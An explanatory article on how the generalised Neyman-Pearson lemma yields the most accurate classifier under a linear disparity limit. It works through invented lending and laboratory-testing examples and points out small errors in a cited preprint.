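# Fair classification as a Neyman-Pearson problem: the most accurate classifier at a given level of disparity

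## What are a fair classifier and a most powerful test?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will not. When a learning algorithm builds such a rule only for accuracy, the rule can treat groups of people, such as women and men, very differently. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to limit these differences. Hypothesis testing also involves a choice between two options, rejecting a hypothesis or keeping it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, gives the best test among those with an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generalised version of that lemma to find the most accurate classifier among those that keep the difference between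 groups within a set level.

### A lender's problem

Suppose a bank has to decide on loan applications, an example that Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) use in the preprint of the same title. For each applicant the bank sees some features X, such as income and education, and a protected attribute A, the group membership (sex, say, or race) across which one wants to compare treatment. A takes the value 0 or 1. The label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The bank cannot see Y when it decides. The most it can hope to know is how likely repayment is, given everything it does see:

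η_a(x) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x)

This is the group-wise regression function, one function of x for each group a. A real bank would have to estimate it from past loans, but the theory starts by assuming the bank knows it exactly.

A randomised classifier is a function f(x,a) that gives the probability of predicting 1 for an applicant with features x in group a. A prediction of 1, written Ŷ = 1, means that the bank grants the loan. An ordinary yes-or-no rule is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1. When f is between 0 and 1, the bank in effect decides the application by tossing a weighted coin. We discuss later whether a lender would ever need to do this.

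Now take accuracy alone. If the bank grants this applicant a loan, it errs with probability 1 − η_a(x). If it refuses, it errs with probability η_a(x). If it grants with probability f, the chance of an error is

f·(1 − η) + (1 − f)·η = η + f·(1 − 2η).

The bank cannot change the first term. The second is negative when η is above 1/2, so f should be 1, its largest value. It is positive when η is below 1/2, so f should be 0. At exactly 1/2 the choice makes no difference. The bank can choose f separately for each applicant, so minimising the chance of error for each one also minimises the overall error rate. The most accurate classifier, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal, therefore predicts 1 when η_a(x) > 1/2 and 0 when η_a(x) < 1/2, with the same cut-off for both groups.

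The two kinds of mistake need not be treated as equally bad. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions to detain defendants before trial. In their setting, Y = 1 means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and each detention has a cost c, measured in units of crime prevented. The best unconstrained rule detains a defendant whenever the risk is at least c. The cut-off is now c instead of 1/2, but there is still only one, and they note that holding everyone to the same standard regardless of race satisfies one important idea of equality.

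A single standard can still produce very unequal results. In the invented figures below, each group has 1,000 applicants, income is the only feature, and the chance of repaying depends on income alone.

| Income | Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 500 | 200 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 0.2 | 200 | 500 |

The Bayes-optimal rule grants loans to everyone with a high or middle income and to nobody else. It misclassifies 22.5% of applicants, the lowest error rate possible with this information. It lends to 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

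### What might count as equal treatment

Whether that gap is unfair depends on what one thinks ought to be equal, and the literature offers several answers.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to predict 1 for the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it from earlier work. The first is that a bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy parity by lending to the same share of each. The second is that where repayment rates differ between groups, a bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate parity. In the invented example, 67% of group 1 and 46% of group 0 would repay, so such a bank would have a gap of 21 percentage points.

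Hardt and his co-authors proposed comparing only the people who would repay. Equality of opportunity holds when both groups have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people with Y = 1 for whom the classifier predicts 1. They write that people who pay back their loan should have "an equal opportunity of getting the loan in the first place".

Predictive equality is the corresponding condition for people with Y = 0. It requires the classifier to predict 1 for the same share of them in both groups, so that the false positive rates are equal. The case for it is easiest to see in the courts. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, the COMPAS risk score had labelled black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white defendants, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues recount. A false positive there means that a person faces harsher treatment for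 a crime they do not go on to commit. In lending, it means a loan to someone who defaults, which the borrower may or may not welcome. The moral weight of the condition therefore depends on what a prediction of 1 does to people.

Equalised odds, also due to Hardt and colleagues, combines equality of opportunity with predictive equality by requiring all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A perfect predictor satisfies it because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in each group.

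All four criteria depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, not on what the features mean or why they are associated with group membership. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can be indistinguishable under every criterion of this kind and still differ in what most people would call fair. A classifier that passes has therefore met a numerical standard, but showing that the standard is the right one takes a separate argument.

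### From parity to a limit

Exact parity may cost a lot of accuracy, and an institution may prefer to tolerate a small difference. To say how small, one turns each criterion into a number. Zeng and colleagues use three signed differences:

- demographic disparity, DD(f) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)
- disparity of opportunity, DO(f) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)
- predictive disparity, PD(f) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

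Each lies between −1 and 1, and the sign shows which group has the higher rate. (The preprint gives the range of a disparity measure as 0 to 1, which is a mistake because the difference is negative whenever group 0 has the higher rate.) The numbers for the bank's most accurate rule are as follows.

| Rate | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share granted a loan | 0.80 | 0.50 | DD = 0.30 |
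| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.78 | DO = 0.16 |
| False positive rate | 0.52 | 0.26 | PD = 0.26 |

The disparity level δ is the largest absolute disparity allowed. At δ = 0.2, the bank's rule is acceptable if the bank cares about opportunity, but not if it cares about either of the other two disparities. The rule also fails equalised odds, which requires both |DO| and |PD| to stay within δ. The "80% rule" in the legal literature instead compares the shares predicted 1 as a ratio. The bank's rule fails this test too, because 0.50 is only 62.5% of 0.80.

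The fair Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest error rate P(Ŷ ≠ Y) among all classifiers f whose disparity satisfies |Dis(f)| ≤ δ, where Dis is the chosen disparity measure. Some classifier always meets the limit, since a bank that refuses everybody or lends to everybody has no disparity of any kind. In the example, though, refusing everybody is wrong for 56.5% of applicants and lending to everybody is wrong for 43.5%. Finding the most accurate classifier within the limit is harder. The argument that produced the 1/2 cut-off no longer works, because whether the bank can refuse one applicant and stay within the limit depends on what it does with the others.

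### A tester's problem

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for rules of behaviour that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run, because they doubted that probability theory could show whether any particular hypothesis is true. A test in their sense is such a rule. It specifies, for each possible observation x, whether to reject a null hypothesis H0 in favour of an alternative H1. In the simplest case, which is the one used here, each hypothesis completely determines the probability of every observation, which is p0(x) if H0 is true and p1(x) if H1 is true.

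A test can make two mistakes: rejecting H0 when it is true, or keeping it when H1 is true. Neyman and Pearson compared this to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which weighs convicting an innocent man against acquitting a guilty one. With a given amount of data, one cannot reduce both risks at once. *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests* (Lehmann and Romano, 2022) describes the usual approach, which is to set a ceiling α on the probability of rejecting H0 when it is true, and under that ceiling make the probability of rejecting H0 when H1 is true as high as possible. The ceiling is the test's level, and the second probability is its power. The customary levels of 0.01 and 0.05 have no deep justification; statisticians first chose standard values to keep their printed tables short, and kept using them out of habit.

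A test, too, may randomise. Let φ(x), between 0 and 1, be the probability of rejecting H0 after observing x. For discrete data the problem is then to choose φ so as to

maximise Σ φ(x)·p1(x), while Σ φ(x)·p0(x) ≤ α.

The solution is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Work out the likelihood ratio p1(x)/p0(x), which measures how much better the alternative accounts for x than the null does. For a suitable cut-off k and a suitable probability γ, the most powerful test at level α is

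- φ(x) = 1 when p1(x)/p0(x) > k
- φ(x) = γ when p1(x)/p0(x) = k
- φ(x) = 0 when p1(x)/p0(x) < k

with k and γ set so that the probability of rejecting a true H0 is exactly α. The 1933 paper assumed continuous probabilities and had no γ. Later textbooks added it to deal with ties.

In another example with invented numbers, a laboratory instrument gives one of four readings. H0 is that the sample is clean, and H1 is that it is contaminated. The laboratory accepts false alarms on 5% of clean samples.

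| Reading | If clean (p0) | If contaminated (p1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| High | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Raised | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Normal | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Lehmann and Romano compare the tester to a shopper with a limited budget, who ranks goods by value per dollar and buys from the top. Here the limit is a 0.05 probability of rejecting falsely. Rejecting on "very high" uses 0.01 of it and rejecting on "high" another 0.03, which leaves 0.01. Always rejecting on "raised" would use 0.10, so the laboratory rejects after a raised reading with probability γ = 0.1. The power is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.53. "Raised" is a weaker reason to reject than "high" because contaminated samples give both readings equally often (the p1 column), while uncontaminated samples give "raised" more often. Using the whole 0.05 on "raised", by rejecting on half of those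 readings, would yield a power of only 0.15.

The proof that nothing beats this is short. Let φ be the test in the lemma and φ* any other test with level α. Where φ is larger than φ*, φ must be above 0, so p1(x) is at least k·p0(x). Where φ is smaller, φ must be below 1, so p1(x) is at most k·p0(x). Either way the product (φ − φ*)·(p1 − k·p0) is never negative. Adding it up over all x gives

power of φ − power of φ* ≥ k·(α − false alarm rate of φ*) ≥ 0.

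The cut-off k is chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals α. It need not be 1. Evans (2026) points out in *Theory of Statistical Inference* that with a large enough α, the best test will sometimes reject H0 on an observation that is more likely under H0 than under H1. If the laboratory accepted false alarms on half of all clean samples, the best test would reject H0 on about 42% of normal readings.

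A most powerful test sometimes has to randomise its decision to reach an exact level, which makes people uneasy. Stanford's *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016) considers 20 tosses of a coin that is either fair or biased towards heads. Rejecting fairness at 15 or more heads gives a false alarm rate of 0.021, and rejecting at 14 or more gives 0.058. To get exactly 0.05, the test must always reject at 15 or more and reject with probability about 0.79 at 14. In practice, most people would rather use a cutoff of 15 and accept some loss of power. With very little data, there may be no usable cutoff. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 20* has a single yes-or-no observation, where "yes" has probability 0.2 under the null and 0.4 under the alternative. At level 0.05, the best test rejects on a quarter of the "yes" answers, and without randomising it could never reject. Randomisation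 is unnecessary when the data are continuous and ties have probability zero.

The bank and the laboratory each choose a number between 0 and 1 for every possible case. The bank wants to minimize errors while keeping a disparity within δ, and the laboratory wants to maximize power while keeping its false alarm rate within α. A false alarm rate cannot be negative, but a disparity can, so it can break its limit in either direction. The laboratory also compares two hypotheses about one sample, while the bank compares two groups within one population. Are these nevertheless the same problem?

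## How does the search for a fair classifier become a Neyman-Pearson problem?

The bank's problem and the laboratory's are the same in that one theorem solves both. The theorem applies to quantities that are linear in the rule, meaning that each possible case contributes a fixed amount multiplied by the number between 0 and 1 that the rule assigns to it. Power and the false alarm rate have this form, and some algebra shows that accuracy and the disparities do too. The 1933 lemma has to be extended to cover the bank's problem, because it deals with a single limit and with probabilities, which are never negative.

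### The generalised lemma

Let φ_0, φ_1, ..., φ_m be known functions of the case x. They can be negative, and they need not be probabilities. Write ∫fφ_i for the total one gets by multiplying f(x) by φ_i(x) and adding up over all x (a sum for discrete data, an integral for continuous data). The problem is to choose a rule f, with values between 0 and 1, so as to

maximise ∫fφ_0, while ∫fφ_i = L_i for i = 1, ..., m,

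with the levels L_i fixed in advance. In the laboratory m was 1, φ_0 was p1 and φ_1 was p0.

Now pick constants c_1, ..., c_m and let f* be a rule with

- f*(x) = 1 when φ_0(x) > c_1φ_1(x) + ... + c_mφ_m(x)
- f*(x) = any number from 0 to 1 when the two sides are equal
- f*(x) = 0 when φ_0(x) < c_1φ_1(x) + ... + c_mφ_m(x)

According to the generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, if f* satisfies all m conditions, no other rule that satisfies them achieves a larger ∫fφ_0.

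The proof is the one for the laboratory with more terms. Let f be any other rule. Where φ_0 is larger than the weighted sum Σc_iφ_i, f* is 1, so f* − f cannot be negative. Where φ_0 is smaller, f* is 0, so f* − f cannot be positive. Either way

(f* − f)·(φ_0 − Σc_iφ_i) ≥ 0.

Adding this up over all x and rearranging gives

∫f*φ_0 − ∫fφ_0 ≥ Σ c_i·(∫f*φ_i − ∫fφ_i).

Both rules hit the same levels L_i, so every bracket on the right is zero, and f* does at least as well as f.

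The proof uses the fact that f lies between 0 and 1, because if f could exceed 1, f* − f could be negative where f* is 1. In the 2024 preprint, Zeng and colleagues state the lemma for competing functions that take any real value, which makes it false. In the laboratory example, a "test" with the value 5 on a very high reading and 0 on the others would have a false alarm rate of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and a "power" of 5 × 0.20 = 1, while the best real test has a power of 0.53. The error doesn't affect the rest of the preprint, which defines classifiers as functions with values between 0 and 1.

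With equality conditions, the constants c_i can have either sign because they multiply zero. Their sign matters when the conditions are of the form "at most L_i". Suppose f* reaches a limit exactly. The bracket is then L_i − ∫fφ_i, which is positive for any rival f that stays below the limit. If c_i is zero or positive, the right-hand side is still at least zero and the proof still holds. If c_i is negative, the right-hand side can be negative, and the inequality no longer rules out a better rival. An exercise in Lehmann's *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (1959) adds a refinement that matters for fairness, which is that f* has to reach a limit exactly only if the corresponding c_i is positive. When c_i is zero, the bracket is multiplied by zero, so f* may stay below L_i.

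The constant c_i is the weight given to each unit of φ_i. Once disparity has a weight, the bank can again decide on each applicant separately, by checking whether φ_0 is greater than the sum of the c_i φ_i.

The lemma can be used to confirm that a proposed rule is optimal once someone has found constants that fit, but it does not provide the constants. With a single false alarm limit, they are easy to find from the list of readings ranked by likelihood ratio, but there is no such list with two limits. In an example from Lehmann, an observation takes one of four values. Its distribution is either P0 or P1 if the hypothesis is true, and Q if the alternative is true. The test must keep its false alarm rate at or below α under both P0 and P1. The first three columns of figures below are his probabilities, in thirteenths, and the last two are weighted sums that fit his answers.

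| Value | P0 | P1 | Q | 0.4·P0 + 0.75·P1 | 0.58·P0 + 0.3·P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.80 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.10 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6.10 | 4.12 |

At α = 5/13, the most powerful test rejects on the values 1 and 3. The lemma confirms this with the constants 0.4 and 0.75, because Q exceeds the first weighted sum only at 1 and 3. At α = 6/13, the most powerful test rejects on 1 and 2, which the constants 0.58 and 0.3 confirm. Raising the ceiling slightly therefore makes the tester stop rejecting on 3. That cannot happen with a single limit, where a higher level only takes the tester further down the same list. These constants are easy to check, but the lemma doesn't provide a way to find them. Lehmann writes that the usual method is to solve the problem for arbitrary constants and then adjust them until the conditions hold.

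### Where the lemma came from

Lehmann credits the version of the lemma with several conditions to a 1936 paper by Neyman and Pearson on what they called unbiased tests, published three years after the original. Suppose a coin may be biased towards either heads or tails. A test that rejects fairness only after many heads can have a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and still miss nearly every coin that favours tails. Requiring the test to be unbiased excludes such tests, because an unbiased test must be least likely to reject when the coin is fair. In this case the requirement is a second linear equation in the test, so finding the best test requires a lemma with two conditions.

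Neyman and Pearson had shown that a rule of the right form is optimal, but not that an optimal rule always exists or that every optimal rule has this form. Dantzig and Wald (1951) proved in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson* that if any rule satisfies the conditions, a best one exists. They also proved that, under a mild restriction, every best rule has the Neyman-Pearson form, apart from changes that do not affect the totals. Their version chooses a set of observations on which to reject, so it has no randomisation. Lehmann's version allows rules with values between 0 and 1, and its restriction is that the levels (L_1, ..., L_m) must not lie on the boundary of the set of levels that rules can achieve.

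George Dantzig had solved the problem as a student. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he mistook two open problems in statistics on Neyman's blackboard at Berkeley for homework, and his solutions became his dissertation. He later helped found linear programming, the study of how to maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints. In an account reproduced by the blog Isegoria, he says his work on the lemma proved that Lagrange multipliers exist for a linear programme with infinitely many variables, each between zero and one. The bank's problem has this form when features are continuous, with one variable for each kind of applicant. The multiplier is the rate at which the highest achievable accuracy rises as more disparity is allowed.

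### Accuracy as a linear quantity

For the bank, a case is a pair (x,a) of an applicant's features x and group a. The sum over cases becomes an average over the population, written E[...], in which each kind of applicant counts in proportion to how common it is.

The chance of an error on one applicant was η + f·(1 − 2η). Averaging over everyone and subtracting from 1 gives

accuracy = P(Y = 0) + E[f(X,A)·(2η_A(X) − 1)].

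The first term is the accuracy of refusing everybody, which doesn't depend on f. The second is the accuracy gained by lending, since approving an applicant instead of refusing them lowers the chance of an error by 2η − 1. In the invented example, refusing everybody is right for 43.5% of applicants, and lending to those with high and middle incomes adds 34 percentage points. The total accuracy is 77.5%, which matches the error rate of 22.5%.

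So φ_0(x,a) = 2η_a(x) − 1.

### Disparity as a linear quantity

Each disparity is the average of f(x,a)w(x,a) for some weight w(x,a). Let p_a be the share of the population in group a, and p_{a,y} the share that is in group a and has label y.

Demographic disparity is the easiest. The share of group a that gets a loan is the average of f over that group. As a population average, this means giving each member of group a the weight 1/p_a and everybody else the weight zero. The disparity is the figure for group 1 minus the figure for group 0. Since 2a − 1 equals 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, one formula covers both:

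w_DD(x,a) = (2a − 1)/p_a.

Disparity of opportunity compares people who would repay, and the bank cannot tell who they are. It does know how likely each applicant is to be one of them. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of features among the people in group a who would repay:

P(X = x | A = a, Y = 1) = η_a(x)·P(X = x, A = a)/p_{a,1}.

The true positive rate of group a is the average of f(x,a) over this distribution. Here it matters that the classifier sees only x and a. Among applicants with the same features in the same group, those who will repay and those who will default get loans at the same rate, so f(x,a) applies to both. Multiplying the formula by f(x,a), adding up over x and taking the difference between the groups gives

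w_DO(x,a) = (2a − 1)·η_a(x)/p_{a,1}.

An applicant thus counts towards the true positive rate in proportion to the chance of repaying. For predictive disparity, which compares people who would default, the same steps with 1 − η_a(x) in place of η_a(x) give

w_PD(x,a) = (2a − 1)·(1 − η_a(x))/p_{a,0}.

All three follow the same pattern: f is averaged over a class of people by weighting each case by the probability that such a person belongs to the class, then dividing by the size of the class. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, use this idea for several protected attributes at once. They show that the usual fairness measures are linear transformations of the selection rates of classes defined by label and protected attributes.

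The table gives the numbers for the invented bank, where each group makes up half of the applicants.

| Applicant | φ_0 = 2η − 1 | w_DD | w_DO | w_PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high income | 0.8 | 2 | 2.69 | 0.61 |
| Group 1, middle income | 0.2 | 2 | 1.79 | 2.42 |
| Group 1, low income | −0.6 | 2 | 0.60 | 4.85 |
| Group 0, high income | 0.8 | −2 | −3.91 | −0.37 |
| Group 0, middle income | 0.2 | −2 | −2.61 | −1.48 |
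| Group 0, low income | −0.6 | −2 | −0.87 | −2.96 |

For demographic disparity, every loan to group 1 widens the gap by the same amount, whoever gets it. For disparity of opportunity, a loan to a high-income member of group 1 widens the gap more than four times as much as a loan to a low-income member, because the high-income member is far more likely to repay. For predictive disparity, the loan to the low-income member widens the gap more. High- and middle-income applicants in group 1 make up 25% and 15% of the whole population, and those in group 0 make up 10% and 15%. Adding up their weights in these proportions gives the bank's most accurate rule disparities of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.26, respectively.

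Zeng and colleagues turn this into two definitions. A disparity measure is linear if, for every population, there is a weight function w for which

Dis(f) = E[f(X,A)·w(X,A)] for every classifier f.

The weight may depend on the population, as it does here through p_a and η_a, but it must not depend on f. This requirement excludes any measure that compares people the classifier has selected, such as the repayment rates of borrowers in the two groups.

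A linear measure is bilinear if its weight also has the form w(x,a) = s_a·η_a(x) + b_a, with constants s_a and b_a for each group. The name refers to being linear twice over, in f and in η_a. All three measures qualify:

- demographic disparity has s_a = 0 and b_a = (2a − 1)/p_a
- disparity of opportunity has s_a = (2a − 1)/p_{a,1} and b_a = 0
- predictive disparity has s_a = −(2a − 1)/p_{a,0} and b_a = (2a − 1)/p_{a,0}

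A measure can be linear without being bilinear. For example, a regulator might look only at high-income applicants and compare the share of each group that gets a loan. The weight is then zero for applicants with low or middle incomes and nonzero for those with high incomes, and no straight line in η fits the weights at all three income levels. The lemma applies to any linear measure. If the measure is also bilinear, the optimal rule reduces to one cut-off on η_a(x) for each group.

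### The correspondence, and where it is loose

Everything is now in the form the lemma requires. With φ_0 = 2η_a(x) − 1, φ_1 = w(x,a) and a single constant t, the multiplier, the candidate rule predicts 1 when

2η_a(x) − 1 > t·w(x,a)

and predicts 0 when the inequality goes the other way.

| Most powerful test | Fair classifier |
|---|---|
| Observation x | Features and group (x,a) |
| Probability of rejecting after x | Probability f(x,a) of predicting 1 |
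| p1(x) | 2η_a(x) − 1 |
| p0(x) | w(x,a) |
| Power | Accuracy, apart from the constant P(Y = 0) |
| False alarm rate | Disparity |
| Level α | Disparity level δ |
| Critical value k | Multiplier t |

Lehmann's version of the theorem guarantees that a suitable t exists, which the lemma alone does not. For each of the three measures, lending to everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0 gives a disparity of 1, and the reverse gives −1. Mixtures of the two rules give every value in between, so any disparity strictly between −1 and 1 is in the interior of the range that classifiers can achieve. For any such value, the theorem therefore gives a multiplier t, and every most accurate classifier with exactly that disparity has the form above, except perhaps where the two sides are equal.

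The two problems are less alike than the table suggests, because disparity weights can be negative and false alarm probabilities cannot. Each time the laboratory decides to reject on another reading, it uses up some of its 5%. A loan to group 1 likewise uses up some of the bank's allowance, but a loan to group 0 gives some back. Applicants therefore can't be ranked by ratio, as the shopper ranks goods by value per dollar. A high-income applicant in group 0 has a ratio φ_0/w_DD of 0.8/(−2) = −0.4, while a low-income applicant in group 1 has a ratio of −0.6/2 = −0.3. A ranking by ratio would put the second applicant first, even though lending to the first raises accuracy and narrows the gap, while lending to the second does the opposite. This is why the rule compares 2η − 1 with t·w instead of comparing (2η − 1)/w with t. The two comparisons give the same answer only when w is positive.

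The bank may also not need its whole allowance. If the most accurate rule already has a disparity within δ, then t = 0 and the bank keeps the cut-off of 1/2, because more disparity does not in itself make a classifier more accurate. In contrast, a tester who has not used up the 5% can always gain power by rejecting more often, unless the power is already 1.

The limit on disparity is also two-sided. One formula in the preprint writes the limit as Dis(f) ≤ δ, without the absolute value that its definition of a fair classifier includes. Read literally, that would permit a bank to refuse all of group 1 and lend to all of group 0. The actual requirement is a pair of limits, Dis(f) ≤ δ and −Dis(f) ≤ δ. The lemma can handle the pair with two constants, c_+ and c_−, neither of them negative, for the weights w and −w. Together they contribute

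c_+·w − c_−·w = (c_+ − c_−)·w,

so the multiplier is t = c_+ − c_−, which can have either sign. When δ is above zero, no classifier can be at both limits at once, and by Lehmann's refinement at most one of the two constants is positive. So t is positive if the gap in favour of group 1 has to shrink, and negative if the gap in favour of group 0 does. At δ = 0 the pair becomes a single equality, and then t can have either sign anyway.

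If the limit on disparity is one-sided, a multiplier of the wrong sign can give a rule that is less accurate than another rule within the limit. Suppose the invented bank's only requirement is that DD must not exceed 0.5, and someone tries t = −0.1. The rule then lends to high- and middle-income applicants in group 1 and to high-income applicants in group 0. Middle-income applicants in group 0 are a tie, because 2η − 1 and t·w are both 0.2. Lending to one third of them makes DD exactly 0.5, with an error rate of 24.5%. By the lemma, this is the most accurate rule whose disparity equals 0.5, but the bank's ordinary rule is also within the limit, with a disparity of 0.30, and has a lower error rate of 22.5%.

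Finally, the bank is not testing a hypothesis, so a disparity level of 0.05 has nothing to do with significance at the 5% level. In this theory, the bank is uncertain only about how each applicant will turn out. Each of the three weights w averages to zero over the population, because lending to everybody creates no disparity, so w is not a probability distribution like p0, which adds up to 1. The loan rate of each group does have the same form as a false alarm rate, since both are the probability of a "yes" under some distribution, and a disparity is the difference between two such rates.

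The Neyman-Pearson lemma can also solve problems that don't involve testing a hypothesis, such as an exercise in Lehmann's 1959 book. An organisation has aptitude scores x for the candidates for a training programme, and wants to admit a proportion α of them so that their expected score Y in the final test is as high as possible. By the lemma, it should admit the candidates for whom the expected value of Y given x is above a cut-off, and may have to draw lots among those exactly at it. If Y is 1 for repaying and 0 for defaulting, this is the problem of a lender who has money for a fixed number of loans. It differs from fair classification only in having no second group to compare with the first.

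### Who made the connection

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, added the second group and called the link to Neyman and Pearson a "novel connection". Others had already shown that the most accurate fair classifiers use a separate cut-off for each group, but had either left the cut-offs unspecified, tied them only indirectly to the disparity level, or worked them out only for perfect parity. The Neyman-Pearson argument gave a formula for the cut-offs at any disparity level. The technical report covers demographic parity in its main text and other criteria, including equal accuracy across groups, one at a time in appendices.

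According to a footnote now in the report, a later paper has largely superseded it and should be cited instead. The later paper, the preprint of February 2024, introduced linear and bilinear measures, which allowed one theorem to replace the separate derivations. It also added methods for several limits at once. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026, with Kevin Jiang as an additional author. Lehmann's exercise had already applied the lemma to selecting people, so the new step in 2022 was to make the difference between groups the quantity under a limit.

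Other researchers have since used the lemma for fairness problems. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) reproduces Lehmann and Romano's version and combines equality of opportunity with Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and minimises the other. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) applies the lemma to data in which a person's features are a whole curve, such as a measurement recorded continuously over time. Curves do not have probability densities in the ordinary sense, so the paper uses Radon-Nikodym derivatives, which express one probability distribution relative to another. The proof still works because its central inequality holds for each case separately, whether the case is a number or a curve.

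## What is the most accurate classifier at a given disparity level?

The lemma leaves the bank with a family of candidate rules, one for each value of the multiplier t. Rearranging the inequality 2η_a(x) − 1 > t·w(x,a) gives them the form

f_t(x,a) = 1 when η_a(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x,a), and f_t(x,a) = 0 otherwise.

At t = 0 this is the ordinary cut-off of 1/2. A positive t raises the cut-off for applicants whose loans add to the disparity (w > 0) and lowers it for applicants whose loans reduce the disparity (w < 0). A negative t does the reverse. The bank still has to find the t that corresponds to its disparity level δ, and it needs a guarantee that no classifier outside the family is more accurate at that level.

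In this section we assume there are no ties, meaning that for every t, the two sides of the inequality are equal with probability zero, so the bank never has to toss a coin. In the 2024 preprint, Zeng and colleagues make the stronger assumption that both η_a(X) and w(X,a) have probability densities. Taken literally, this would exclude demographic disparity, because its weight is the same for everyone in a group and so has no density. For the three standard measures, it is enough that no single value of η_a(X) has positive probability in either group. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) restates the theorem with this weaker condition.

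### A lender with two groups of unequal size

The three income levels in the earlier example produce ties, so this example uses a different invented lender. Group 1 makes up 80% of its applicants and group 0 makes up 20%. The chance of repaying, η, is uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0, so nobody in group 0 has a better than 80% chance of repaying.

With a cut-off of 1/2 for everyone, the bank lends to 50% of group 1. It lends to 37.5% of group 0, since 0.3 out of that group's range of 0.8 lies above 1/2. The demographic disparity is 0.125.

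The weight w_DD is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for group 1 and −1/0.2 = −5 for group 0. Putting these into f_t gives cut-offs of

- 1/2 + 0.625t for group 1
- 1/2 − 2.5t for group 0.

The bank then lends to a share 0.5 − 0.625t of group 1 and a share 0.375 + 3.125t of group 0, so that

DD(t) = 0.125 − 3.75t.

The formula holds for t between −0.12 and 0.2. Outside that range, the cut-off for group 0 is below 0 or above 0.8, and moving it further changes no one's classification.

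### What happens as t grows

D(t) denotes the disparity of f_t. In the example, D(t) falls in a straight line as t increases. For other populations and other linear measures, its graph may not be straight, but D(t) never increases with t.

To see why, follow a single applicant while t increases. If w is zero, t has no effect on the decision. Otherwise the decision changes exactly once, when t passes the value

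(2η_a(x) − 1)/w(x,a),

which we can call the applicant's switching point. An applicant with a positive weight has a loan before the switching point and loses it there. An applicant with a negative weight has no loan before the switching point and gains one there. Taking a loan away from someone with a positive weight lowers the disparity, and so does giving a loan to someone with a negative weight. Every switch therefore lowers the disparity, and D(t) can never rise.

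The error rate can be tracked in the same way. If an applicant's switching point is positive, 2η − 1 has the same sign as w. When w is positive, η is above 1/2, so once t passes the switching point the bank refuses somebody who would probably repay. When w is negative, η is below 1/2, so the bank instead lends to somebody who would probably default. In both cases the chance of an error on this applicant goes up by |2η − 1|, so the error rate rises as t moves up from zero. For applicants with negative switching points, 2η − 1 and w have opposite signs, and the error rate rises as t moves down from zero.

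In the example, an applicant in group 0 with a 45% chance of repaying has a switching point of (0.9 − 1)/(−5) = 0.02. An applicant in group 1 with a 51.25% chance of repaying has the same switching point, 0.025/1.25 = 0.02. So when t reaches 0.02, the bank starts lending to the first applicant and stops lending to the second, although the second is more likely to repay.

Zeng and colleagues prove both facts in the preprint by integrating over the applicants who switch. (They write in the last line of the proof that error is non-increasing in |t|, but it should be non-decreasing.) The result applies only to values of t on the same side of zero, so we can't use it to determine whether t = 0.1 gives a higher or lower error rate than t = −0.1, but the bank never has to make that comparison.

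### Which t to use

The theorem is that the bank should use the t closest to zero that meets the limit. In symbols,

t(δ) = the t with the smallest |t| among those with |D(t)| ≤ δ,

and f_t with this t is a fair Bayes-optimal classifier. The argument depends on where the unconstrained rule starts.

If |D(0)| ≤ δ, the bank keeps its ordinary rule, with t(δ) = 0.

If D(0) > δ, group 1 has too large an advantage. Negative values of t don't help, because they make the disparity at least as large as D(0). As t increases from zero, D(t) falls continuously, since without ties no sizeable group of applicants switches at the same value of t. When t is very large, the bank lends to almost everyone with a negative weight and almost nobody with a positive one. Each of the three standard weights averages zero over the population, so some applicants have negative weights and D(t) eventually falls below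 zero, passing δ on the way. Let t be the first value at which D(t) = δ. Every member of the family that meets the limit has a multiplier at least this large, and so an error rate at least as high.

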